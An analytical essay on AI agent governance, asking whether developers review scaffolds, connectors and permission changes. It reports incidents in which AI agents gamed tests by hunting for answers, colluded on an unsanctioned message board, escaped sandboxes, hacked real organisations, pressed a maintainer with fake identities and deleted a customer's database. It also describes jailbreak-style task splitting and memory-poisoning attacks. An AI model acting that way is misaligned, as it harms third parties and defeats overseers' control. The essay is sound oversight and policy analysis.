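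The survey also included Google's Gemini assistant and its Gemini Enterprise platform, but neither is among the four. It left out agents that can only write code, so it probably left out Jules, Google's coding agent.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the agents operated at frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Leon Staufer, the lead researcher, said that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agents built on it. Some figures in the university's announcement differ from the paper's. For example, the announcement gives 198 fields with no public information, while the paper gives 227, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

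The Index is good evidence that agent developers publish little about safety, but weaker evidence about whether their products were reviewed under a safety framework. Many of the 30 products come from companies that build on someone else's model and may have no frontier safety framework at all. For example, HubSpot's sales and marketing agents run on OpenAI's models. The lack of a card for these agents doesn't mean HubSpot broke a promise to assess catastrophic risk.

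The survey also deliberately recorded features of the agent, not of the model inside it. An agent could therefore count as having no card of its own even if its developer had tested the model thoroughly with a browser and a terminal and reported the results in the model's card. Staufer and colleagues found that seven agents came from frontier companies that publish cards covering catastrophic risks, misuse and autonomy. Only four agents had their own cards, so about three of the seven seem to rely on the model's card alone, which would be acceptable to someone who favours testing the model once.

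The AI Agent Index does not show whether disclosure is improving. According to its *Further Details*, the previous edition used different criteria and covered 67 systems, including many smaller ones.

### OpenAI's cards in late 2026

OpenAI now documents changes to its models more often than it did when it released GPT-4.1. In late November 2026, the eight newest entries on its *Deployment safety* page included an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, an October update to two smaller GPT-6 models, and a further update, dated 29 October, to one of those two. Even fairly minor versions seem to get some kind of safety document.

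Seven of the eight entries are named after a model or a model update. The other, ChatGPT Images 2.6, is named like a product, though its card covers model capabilities as well as safeguards. None is named after an agent product, a memory feature or a change in permissions.

That sample is narrow. The entries appear to go back only to October, so they can't show whether OpenAI published a card for ChatGPT Work, the agent product it announced in July. A card named after a model may also include tests of products that use the model. But a customer who wanted to know whether OpenAI had assessed a particular feature would have to search the model cards, and might not know which one to read.

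### Reviews that stay unpublished

OpenAI's staff may have briefly considered Atlas or the memory expansion and written a short note concluding that neither could bring a model near a threshold.

Companies could also have launched the features without checking them against their frameworks. Outsiders can't tell which happened. Companies could make this clear by publishing a sentence or two with each major feature, saying whether staff had checked it against the framework and why they had or hadn't gone further. OpenAI disclosed roughly that much about deep research on 3 February 2025, after one day of public criticism and three weeks before the system card was ready.

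## Whether a developer can review what outsiders build on its models

A developer can test the most popular outside products that use its model and monitor how customers use the model, but it can't examine every scaffold people connect to it. Outsiders can give their own agents memory, tools or looser permissions, or let them run overnight, without telling the developer. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it also loses most of its ability to monitor or stop the model's use.

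### Three ways to reach a model

Most outside agents reach a model through a paid interface. Suppose an accounting firm builds an agent that pays invoices:

1. The firm's scaffold sends the developer's servers a prompt containing an invoice and a list of tools.
2. The model returns a command to make the payment.
3. The scaffold, running on the firm's computers, makes the payment or asks an employee first.
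4. The scaffold reports the result in its next request.

When a company builds an agent on a developer's model, the developer runs only the model, but it can see what the company's scaffold sends and what the model returns. It can therefore tell, for example, that the agent has a payment tool, but not whether an employee approves each payment.

Connectors bring outsiders' software into products, including the developer's own products. The most common standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they surveyed supported it. An MCP server gives the model tools, such as one that searches a company's files.

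The third route is open weights, where the developer publishes the model and anyone with enough computing power can run it.

| Route | What the developer can see | What it can forbid or slow | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid interface | Requests, answers and any tool results the scaffold sends back | It can ban uses in its terms, and delay or block suspicious requests | Access for one user or a whole customer |
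| Connector in the developer's own product | Calls to the connector and the data that comes back | It can require the user's approval for calls | The connector's place in its directory |
| Open weights | Nothing, unless it also hosts the model | It can ban uses in a licence, which is hard to enforce | Only future versions |

### Controls on the paid interface

OpenAI runs automated classifiers on requests from companies that build on its models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a customer that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the customer's access to the model. OpenAI can also delay an answer while it runs more checks.

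OpenAI often can't tell which of a customer's users sent a request. It asks companies to attach an anonymous identifier for each user so that it can block one person without blocking everybody. The identifiers are "recommended but not required". Without them, thousands of people may look like a single customer, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the whole organisation can lose access because of suspected hacking.

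OpenAI restricts access to its specialist cybersecurity models more strictly. It approves a particular person or service to use a particular model in a particular product. In managed workspaces, it also forbids approved organisations from extending this access to their customers. But approval "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". OpenAI tells customers to check each proposed action, keep audit logs and ask a person about risky changes, but customers must build these checks themselves.

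Anthropic relies partly on stored prompts and answers to review what outsiders build on its models. It keeps them for at least 30 days by default for its most capable models, which are listed in *Covered Models*, even when customers reach those models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The company says some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

Some customers, especially in regulated industries, objected to Anthropic holding their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still look for misuse, but they send their warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. A bank will probably act on a warning that someone has stolen its credentials, but a company has less reason to act when its own product caused the warning.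 Anthropic's usage rules and real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic, including that of eligible customers whose data Anthropic does not store for now.

### Controls on connectors

Anthropic keeps a directory of connectors for Claude and reviews submissions both when they arrive and afterwards. It can require fixes for a connector to stay listed. A checkmark means Anthropic has verified the connector, though it warns that "Verification isn't a security audit". The label "Community" means Anthropic has screened the connector but not reviewed it in depth.

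Developers can change a connector's tools at any time, so the version a customer uses may not be the one Anthropic reviewed. Users can also add an unlisted connector if they have its web address, so removing a dangerous connector from the directory makes it harder to find but doesn't disable it. Anthropic doesn't run the connectors' servers or control what they do with users' data.

OpenAI leaves more of this to the companies that use its interface. It warns them that a malicious MCP server can steal any sensitive data in the model's input. The sample code beside the warning connects to a server that rolls dice for Dungeons & Dragons, and sets the approval requirement to "never". That setting is harmless for dice, but a programmer who copied it for a payment tool would remove the user's chance to refuse a payment.

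### Who tested OpenClaw, Manus and Cursor

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers with a model of their choice. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) calls it the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026. It has full access to the user's computer and can connect to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe.

Outside researchers have tested OpenClaw several times and published the results. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, recorded every message and action in 34 test cases. The agent was fairly consistent on reliability tests. It failed mostly when instructions were vague, the goal was open-ended or a harmful request looked innocent.

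*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested OpenClaw with six models and no added defences, and found that the choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83% of the attacks, while DeepSeek V3.2 blocked 17%. The scaffold matters too. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw, Moonshot's own cloud version, and found clearly different risks in the two.

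*Your Agent, Their Asset* mainly blames the agent's design. The researchers ran 12 attack scenarios on a live copy of OpenClaw with four models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They corrupted what the agent keeps between sessions, and the attacks often succeeded with every model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 83% result, because a well-trained model may refuse an openly malicious command and still trust a corrupted note that the scaffold presents as its own memory.

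These studies mainly tested whether attackers could hijack the agent or whether it would make harmful mistakes. They weren't designed to measure whether OpenClaw brings a model closer to a framework's capability thresholds. They do show that testing a popular scaffold is practical, since outsiders did it without special access to the models. Anthropic, Google or OpenAI could do the same with its own model, and may have done so privately.

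Much less is public about Manus, a general-purpose agent built on other companies' models. Staufer and colleagues found information for only one of its eight safety fields, tying it with Moonshot for the least in the survey. HubSpot's business agents fall in between. The security firm PacketLabs tried to break into them, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform like HubSpot's can't foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and that the customers can't inspect the model.

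OpenAI's decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows how a developer can use a contract. OpenAI announced the decision in August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and ruled out supplying future models. OpenAI said its experience with Elon Musk's other companies meant it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms.

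OpenAI wrote that it typically uses custom contracts with large partners, partly to ensure that an integration "provides for safety at scale". It didn't say what Cursor's contract required or whether anyone had tested its models in Cursor's agent. Its stated reason for leaving was distrust of the new owner, not a bad test result.

Despite the withdrawal, programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key, according to *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. The same scaffold could therefore keep running the same models after the contract ended. IDC also notes that the decision turns access to models into a competitive tool. OpenAI sells a rival coding agent, so outsiders may find it hard to tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

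Anthropic had restricted OpenClaw in a similar way that April, when it stopped letting customers run the agent on their Claude subscriptions, citing capacity. The Next Web (2026) reported that one copy of OpenClaw running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's normal prices, while the top subscription cost $200 a month. The Decoder reported that customers could still connect OpenClaw through the paid interface. The episode shows that Anthropic can notice when an outside scaffold becomes popular and change the terms on which people use it.

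### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. It says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

The attackers built their own scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to hacking tools through MCP. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. The scaffold kept track of progress between sessions and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The attackers also claimed to be security staff doing authorised tests.

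Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's monitoring detected the sustained activity in mid-September, after the attackers had launched their campaign. Over the next ten days the company investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It later improved its classifiers and began work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. But Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, so it couldn't rule out that they had also used other companies' models.

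Several experts doubted how autonomous the operation was. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called it a hybrid of AI and human direction and found the 90% figure hard to accept. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but worried about how much of the coordination the AI had handled.

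Others questioned the evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces defenders use to look for the same attacker. Without them, outsiders couldn't easily check Anthropic's account. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get the models to comply so much more than everyone else can.

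These objections weaken the claim that Claude did nearly all the work, but they matter less to who can review an outsider's scaffold. Even if Claude did only half the work, the group had combined an available product with common tools in a way that Anthropic hadn't approved, and Anthropic learned of it by monitoring the group's use of the model.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. This fits its account of GTG-1002, but the sample contains only people Anthropic caught, so it would leave out an attacker whose scaffold made the work look normal.

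### Testing for unknown scaffolds or reviewing known ones

One conclusion people draw from cases like these is that the most a developer can do is test its model with strong scaffolds and then monitor how customers use it. No developer could have reviewed GTG-1002's scaffold, because the group kept it private. But Anthropic's testers could have built something similar from open-source tools, and a test with it might have shown what the model could do.

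This approach relies on monitoring to catch what the tests miss. Monitoring works best if the developer can connect requests across days and accounts, so Anthropic's exceptions to data storage matter. It also works better against misuse than against bad design. For example, an agent that pays invoices without asking anyone may send only normal requests before it pays the wrong person.

Developers can do more about the scaffolds they know of. They can set conditions for integrators (companies that build products on their models), test popular scaffolds, and test new ones as they spread. Developers can already attach conditions to access, as OpenAI does with its custom contracts and its rules for cybersecurity models. A contract could also require an integrator to identify its users, report its default permissions, and give notice before loosening them.

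Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their survey used GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The three developers of those models could therefore cover much of the market by testing the most popular agents. Staufer and colleagues also argue that documents that cover only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

But an integrator may switch to another company's model if a developer demands a lot of testing, since nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from several companies. A scaffold can also change the week after a test, and a developer may struggle to check what an integrator tells it about permissions.

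I think the two approaches suit different dangers. A determined attacker can build a private scaffold, so strong tests and monitoring are the main protection against deliberate misuse. Ordinary users mostly choose popular agents, and their problems are more often that the agent is hijacked or makes an expensive mistake. Testing OpenClaw would do little to stop a group like GTG-1002, but it could protect many people who give it access to their email.

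### Why open weights are different

A developer has less control over how its model is used once it publishes the weights. Moonshot offers Kimi K2.5 through KimiClaw, which runs on Moonshot's cloud service, so the company can monitor requests, change the scaffold or close an account. But Moonshot has also published the model's weights, which anyone can run in OpenClaw on other computers. Moonshot doesn't receive those requests. If it found that OpenClaw made the model dangerous, it could warn people but couldn't disconnect them.

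A licence can forbid harmful uses or require integrators to test their products, but a spy agency or a criminal group will ignore it, and the developer may never learn that such a group has a copy of the model. Training the model to refuse malicious commands offers some protection because it will refuse them on any computer, but anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing.

A company that rents out computing power to run open models could still monitor its own customers. That would help with models too large for most people to run themselves, although a banned customer could move to another host or buy the hardware.

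A developer can't withdraw open weights after a later review, so it has to rely mostly on the test before release. The safety margin has to cover every scaffold and every round of fine-tuning for as long as people keep copies, not just until the next review, and nobody can forecast all of that with much confidence. The developer can still retest the model when a better scaffold appears. The results might give defenders some warning and give the developer a reason to keep the next model's weights private.

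## Whether changed access and permissions can cause severe harm

In 2026, AI agents running with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of several real organisations. They took credentials and private data, but the reported harm was far below severe harm as defined in OpenAI's frameworks, and nearly all of it came from tests or internal use. The size of the harm matters because ordinary product review is enough only if failures in new features cause limited harm.

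### Two bars for severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least 200 times as high.

Both documents are about the risk of such harm, so an incident can cause far less harm than either threshold and still be a warning. If an agent breaks into one hospital's records and copies a few files, the damage is small, but the same agent might have been able to shut down the hospital's network.

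The type of behaviour matters as well as the cost. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines "loss of control" to include autonomous conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. An agent that steals passwords arguably fits that description even if nobody loses much money. The Preparedness Framework also says that if a model could carry out a long cyberattack by itself and bypass OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring, OpenAI might lose its ability to track and reduce all the other risks.

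### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic action reviews that OpenAI uses in its products.

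Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with its normal safeguards, played a smaller part.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal services. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several groups of servers.

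Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from an outside investigation by METR and Redwood. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July.

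Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to the same evaluation, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents did limited damage. One changed a private code repository at Hugging Face, but the change never reached the live service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had hacked four other unnamed services. OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, describes limited access to other companies' environments and says the agents exploited only one service besides Hugging Face.

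The damage was probably limited partly because the agents were looking for test answers. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Someone with the same access who intended harm could have done much more damage, for instance by tampering with files that other companies download from Hugging Face.

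OpenAI first responded by pausing frontier models in its research clusters if their runs could execute code, so for a time the models' access to tools determined which work stopped.

### How the same models behaved under other conditions

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during this kind of evaluation. In preliminary experiments, giving the model a production scaffold with its standing instructions could cut the rate more than 100-fold. Because the comparison changed the software and instructions around the model, it is the most direct evidence from these incidents that a model's surroundings affect harmful behaviour.

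Suppose a model with only basic instructions attacks an outside system in 1 of every 100 difficult hacking tasks, and the production setup cuts this to 1 in 10,000. Over 50,000 tasks, the expected number of attacks falls from 500 to 5. If the company later rewrote its standing instructions and lost the whole benefit, the expected number would return to 500 with no change to the model's weights.

OpenAI wrote that the rate "can drop" 100-fold, so that figure may be the best result rather than the typical one. OpenAI also changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. And the test used hacking tasks, some possibly unsolvable, that few ordinary customers would set.

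OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the breach and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But the reviewer was not in place when the agents took those actions. If it had blocked them, they might have stopped or tried something else.

OpenAI also found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. Difficult tasks had a similar effect. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

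This is relevant to background execution because an overnight mode gives an agent more time to keep trying after the intended approach fails. But an ordinary office task is much less likely to lead an agent to hack, and OpenAI's products have checks that the evaluation lacked.

### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so there were three victims.

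Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that provided the test environment. They kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse.

Anthropic considers the breach by Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

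These attacks didn't require unusual skill, since Claude mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. A capability test that measured only whether Claude could find difficult new software flaws would have missed this kind of danger. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

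But the three models didn't all behave the same way. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation. The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few for a proper comparison, but they suggest that the choice of model affects the outcome even when access is equally loose.

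Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened. If so, its customers weren't exposed to the same danger, and removing those safeguards would be a much more serious product change than adding a typical feature.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks, with 122 runs. The institute allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

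In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Its staff stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

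About 8% of AISI's runs involved an unsanctioned action, while about 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a breach. AISI counted failed attempts, Anthropic counted successful break-ins, and the tasks differed. Neither figure measures how often an agent would do something similar in ordinary use.

AISI explains that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been standard in its cyber tests, and that it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Because the models had changed while their access stayed the same, a rule that required a review only when someone added a tool or permission would have missed the problem.

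Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI and a second organisation had both found new cases of similar behaviour, and that some attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

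### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work unattended for very long periods. Only a limited group of staff had access, and OpenAI monitored their use, but the model still did things that the company's existing pre-deployment tests hadn't caught.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve.

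The GitHub post did very little harm. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cited it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
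- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran.

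OpenAI restored limited access to the long-horizon model and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It published that finding on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The finding covers only employees' monitored use of the model, not OpenAI's cyber tests.

Of the 2026 incidents, this is the closest to a background execution feature causing trouble, because the model had more time to work around obstacles. But OpenAI had trained it specifically for long tasks, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a company gave an older model an overnight mode. OpenAI also changed both the model and its safeguards before restoring access, which makes it impossible to tell how much the monitoring alone helped.

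### A coding agent that deleted a customer's database

Agents in ordinary use have caused damage too. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database and its backups with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

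A company called Railway hosted the database. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found an access token stored on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion. Railway's system treated this like any other authorised request. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect immediately.

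Railway later recovered the data. It also began allowing 48 hours to reverse deletions requested by software, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Crane had blamed both the agent and Railway's infrastructure, Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

The agent could do this because it had a token that allowed it to delete things; it didn't need advanced hacking ability. PocketOS would have learned little about the risk from testing Opus 4.6 for dangerous cyber capabilities. A token with narrower permissions, or a rule that a person must approve deletions, could have prevented the loss.

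The case also supports leaving such failures to ordinary product review. The customer noticed immediately, the damage was recoverable, and Railway fixed the main weakness with a routine engineering change. Even the Frontier Governance Framework's $1 billion threshold would require an enormous number of similar losses.

### Whether a feature change alone could be enough

None of these incidents clearly followed from a consumer feature change alone. The Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three incidents and AISI's 19 actions all happened in tests with safeguards removed. OpenAI's long-horizon model was new and available only inside the company. PocketOS was using an ordinary product, but the known causes were a stored token and Railway's deletion rules, not a new feature from Cursor or Anthropic. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign also used a product already on sale, but the attackers had added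 the hacking tools themselves.

This is only weak evidence that feature changes are safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI found most of these incidents by investigating their own tests, so the problems they found were likely to be in tests. If a memory feature had caused a series of small losses, the evidence would more likely be in customer complaints, insurance claims or court records.

A feature could cause severe harm in two main ways. One is a single attack on something important, such as a power grid or a hospital network. An agent would need access to the target and enough ability to exploit it, and the tests suggest that some current models have considerable ability. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that agents working together can breach "hardened production environments". The incident fell far below the bar for severe harm, but this capability is close to the Preparedness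 Framework's High threshold for cybersecurity, which describes capabilities that OpenAI expects could lead to severe harm.

Looser permissions could plausibly contribute to a disaster with a model that capable, especially if they removed one of the few checks on the agent. The same permissions would usually lead to smaller accidents with a much weaker model. But Anthropic's incidents show that even basic techniques can work against real companies, so a model that scores low on difficult hacking tests could still do serious damage if an important system is badly protected.

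One mistake could also cause severe harm by affecting a huge number of people. If a faulty default in a popular assistant cost each of 100 million users $10, the total would be $1 billion. Reaching $200 billion would take an average loss of $2,000 per user. Losses that large seem unlikely, since companies usually release features gradually and could switch off a faulty one once users complained. But if the assistant made irreversible payments overnight, a lot of the money could be gone before anyone complained.

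It is unclear whether OpenAI would count 100 million small losses as a "single incident" under its Frontier Governance Framework. Accidental payments also don't clearly belong to any of the Preparedness Framework's three risk areas, so the product team would probably be responsible for preventing them, even if the total damage were very large.

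## What outside critics propose, and what it would cost

None of the major frameworks clearly requires a review before a company adds memory or an overnight schedule to an assistant it already sells. Outside groups have proposed four triggers for a review: a list of material changes, a fixed calendar, a measured jump in performance, or an incident. Of these, only the list would reliably start a review before customers get the feature. Fully reviewing every agent feature would cost far too much for a company that ships hundreds a year, but the company could afford to screen each one quickly and fully review any that raise doubts.

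### Four triggers for a review

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, last updated in November 2025, shows how a developer might comply with the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. METR doesn't present it as a recommendation or believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels, but it is the most detailed outside text on when to retest a model.

During development, METR's hypothetical developer runs quick tests before more teams get access, before the model takes on significant internal work, and "before granting the model new tools and other abilities". The developer does a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again whenever its capabilities, propensities (tendencies such as deception), configurations or affordances change materially. An August 2025 version of the draft counts lack of oversight and the number of users as affordances, so looser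 permissions or a much wider release could require a full assessment even if the model's weights haven't changed.

Sharkey and colleagues would go further than METR's draft and audit any proposed change in affordances. METR's draft lets staff decide what is material, and it ties the quick tests to development, so it isn't clear that a tool added after release would get a quick test.

Under METR's draft, the developer also repeats the full assessment of its most capable models "at least every six months", but can skip it if the models' capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar exception that mentions only capabilities. A model that had gained a browser and an overnight schedule could therefore miss its six-monthly check under OpenAI's wording but not under METR's. For product changes, this difference probably matters more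 than whether the interval is three months or six.

A measured jump in performance can also trigger a quick test. METR's draft calls for one at each doubling of effective compute, or "when the model demonstrates new capabilities on benchmarks". The benchmark trigger should catch a scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking, if someone runs the benchmark with that scaffold, but it won't catch a change in permissions.

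METR supports reviews after incidents and urged independent investigations of root causes after the Hugging Face breach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, now includes an indicator for how each one responded to major incidents. A review triggered by an incident can cover cases that nobody thought to list, such as the GTG-1002 group's private scaffold, but only after something has gone wrong.

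The table shows when each trigger would probably have led to a review of some known launches. The calendar column assumes a review every six months that includes the product's tools and permissions.

| Launch | List of material changes | Calendar | Jump in performance | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Before launch | Within six months | Perhaps, because it did better on hard biology questions | Only if something went wrong |
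| ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, 2025 | Before launch, if staff judged them material | Within six months | Probably not | Only if something went wrong |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | Before launch, if staff judged it material | Within six months | Probably not | Soon after launch, when people posted successful attacks |
| Claude in Chrome, fewer approvals, August 2026 | Before launch, if staff judged the change material | Within six months | No | Only if something went wrong |

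OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT agent anyway, because it came with a new model. A repeat of that assessment six months later, in January 2026, would have come about three months after people began using Atlas.

A list of access changes would also miss cases like AISI's test runs, where the models improved but their access stayed the same. A developer would therefore need to keep its usual review of new models alongside any list of product changes.

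### What the ratings reward

Public ratings could push companies to adopt such triggers, but the main ratings give retesting little weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a research organisation. One criterion is how often the company promises to evaluate its models. Anthropic scored 100%, Naver 90% and Microsoft 75%, while seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, scored 10% or less. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

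OpenAI scored 90% for the strength of its elicitation, the highest of the twelve, and 0% for the frequency of its evaluations. These scores are consistent with a company that relies on testing each model once.

Another criterion is how a framework accounts for later improvements such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. No company scored above 50% on this, and seven again scored 10% or less. But this criterion and frequency together make up only 8% of the score for risk treatment, one of four parts of the overall rating. A company could therefore ignore retesting and lose very little of its overall score. Anthropic's perfect score for frequency is out of date, because the company replaced its testing schedule with regular Risk Reports two months after SaferAI published its ratings.

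SaferAI comes closest to addressing product changes in a criterion about thresholds. It gives credit to frameworks whose thresholds cover more than the model's capabilities, such as better scaffolding or the population that uses the AI. A company that fully met this criterion might have to act when a feature reached 100 million more people, even if the model's test scores hadn't changed.

The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's indicators for its own section on frameworks but leaves the grading to independent experts. In July 2026 the experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically concerns retesting after a product change, although one covers continuous monitoring throughout the AI's life. The institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than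 after". OpenAI's stage reviews, which it described in November, roughly do this for its own staff. The institute's main recommendations include nothing similar for features released to customers.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as one of the elements the frameworks share. Its description of this element gives testing "after deployment" as an example but doesn't specify which product changes should lead to a test.

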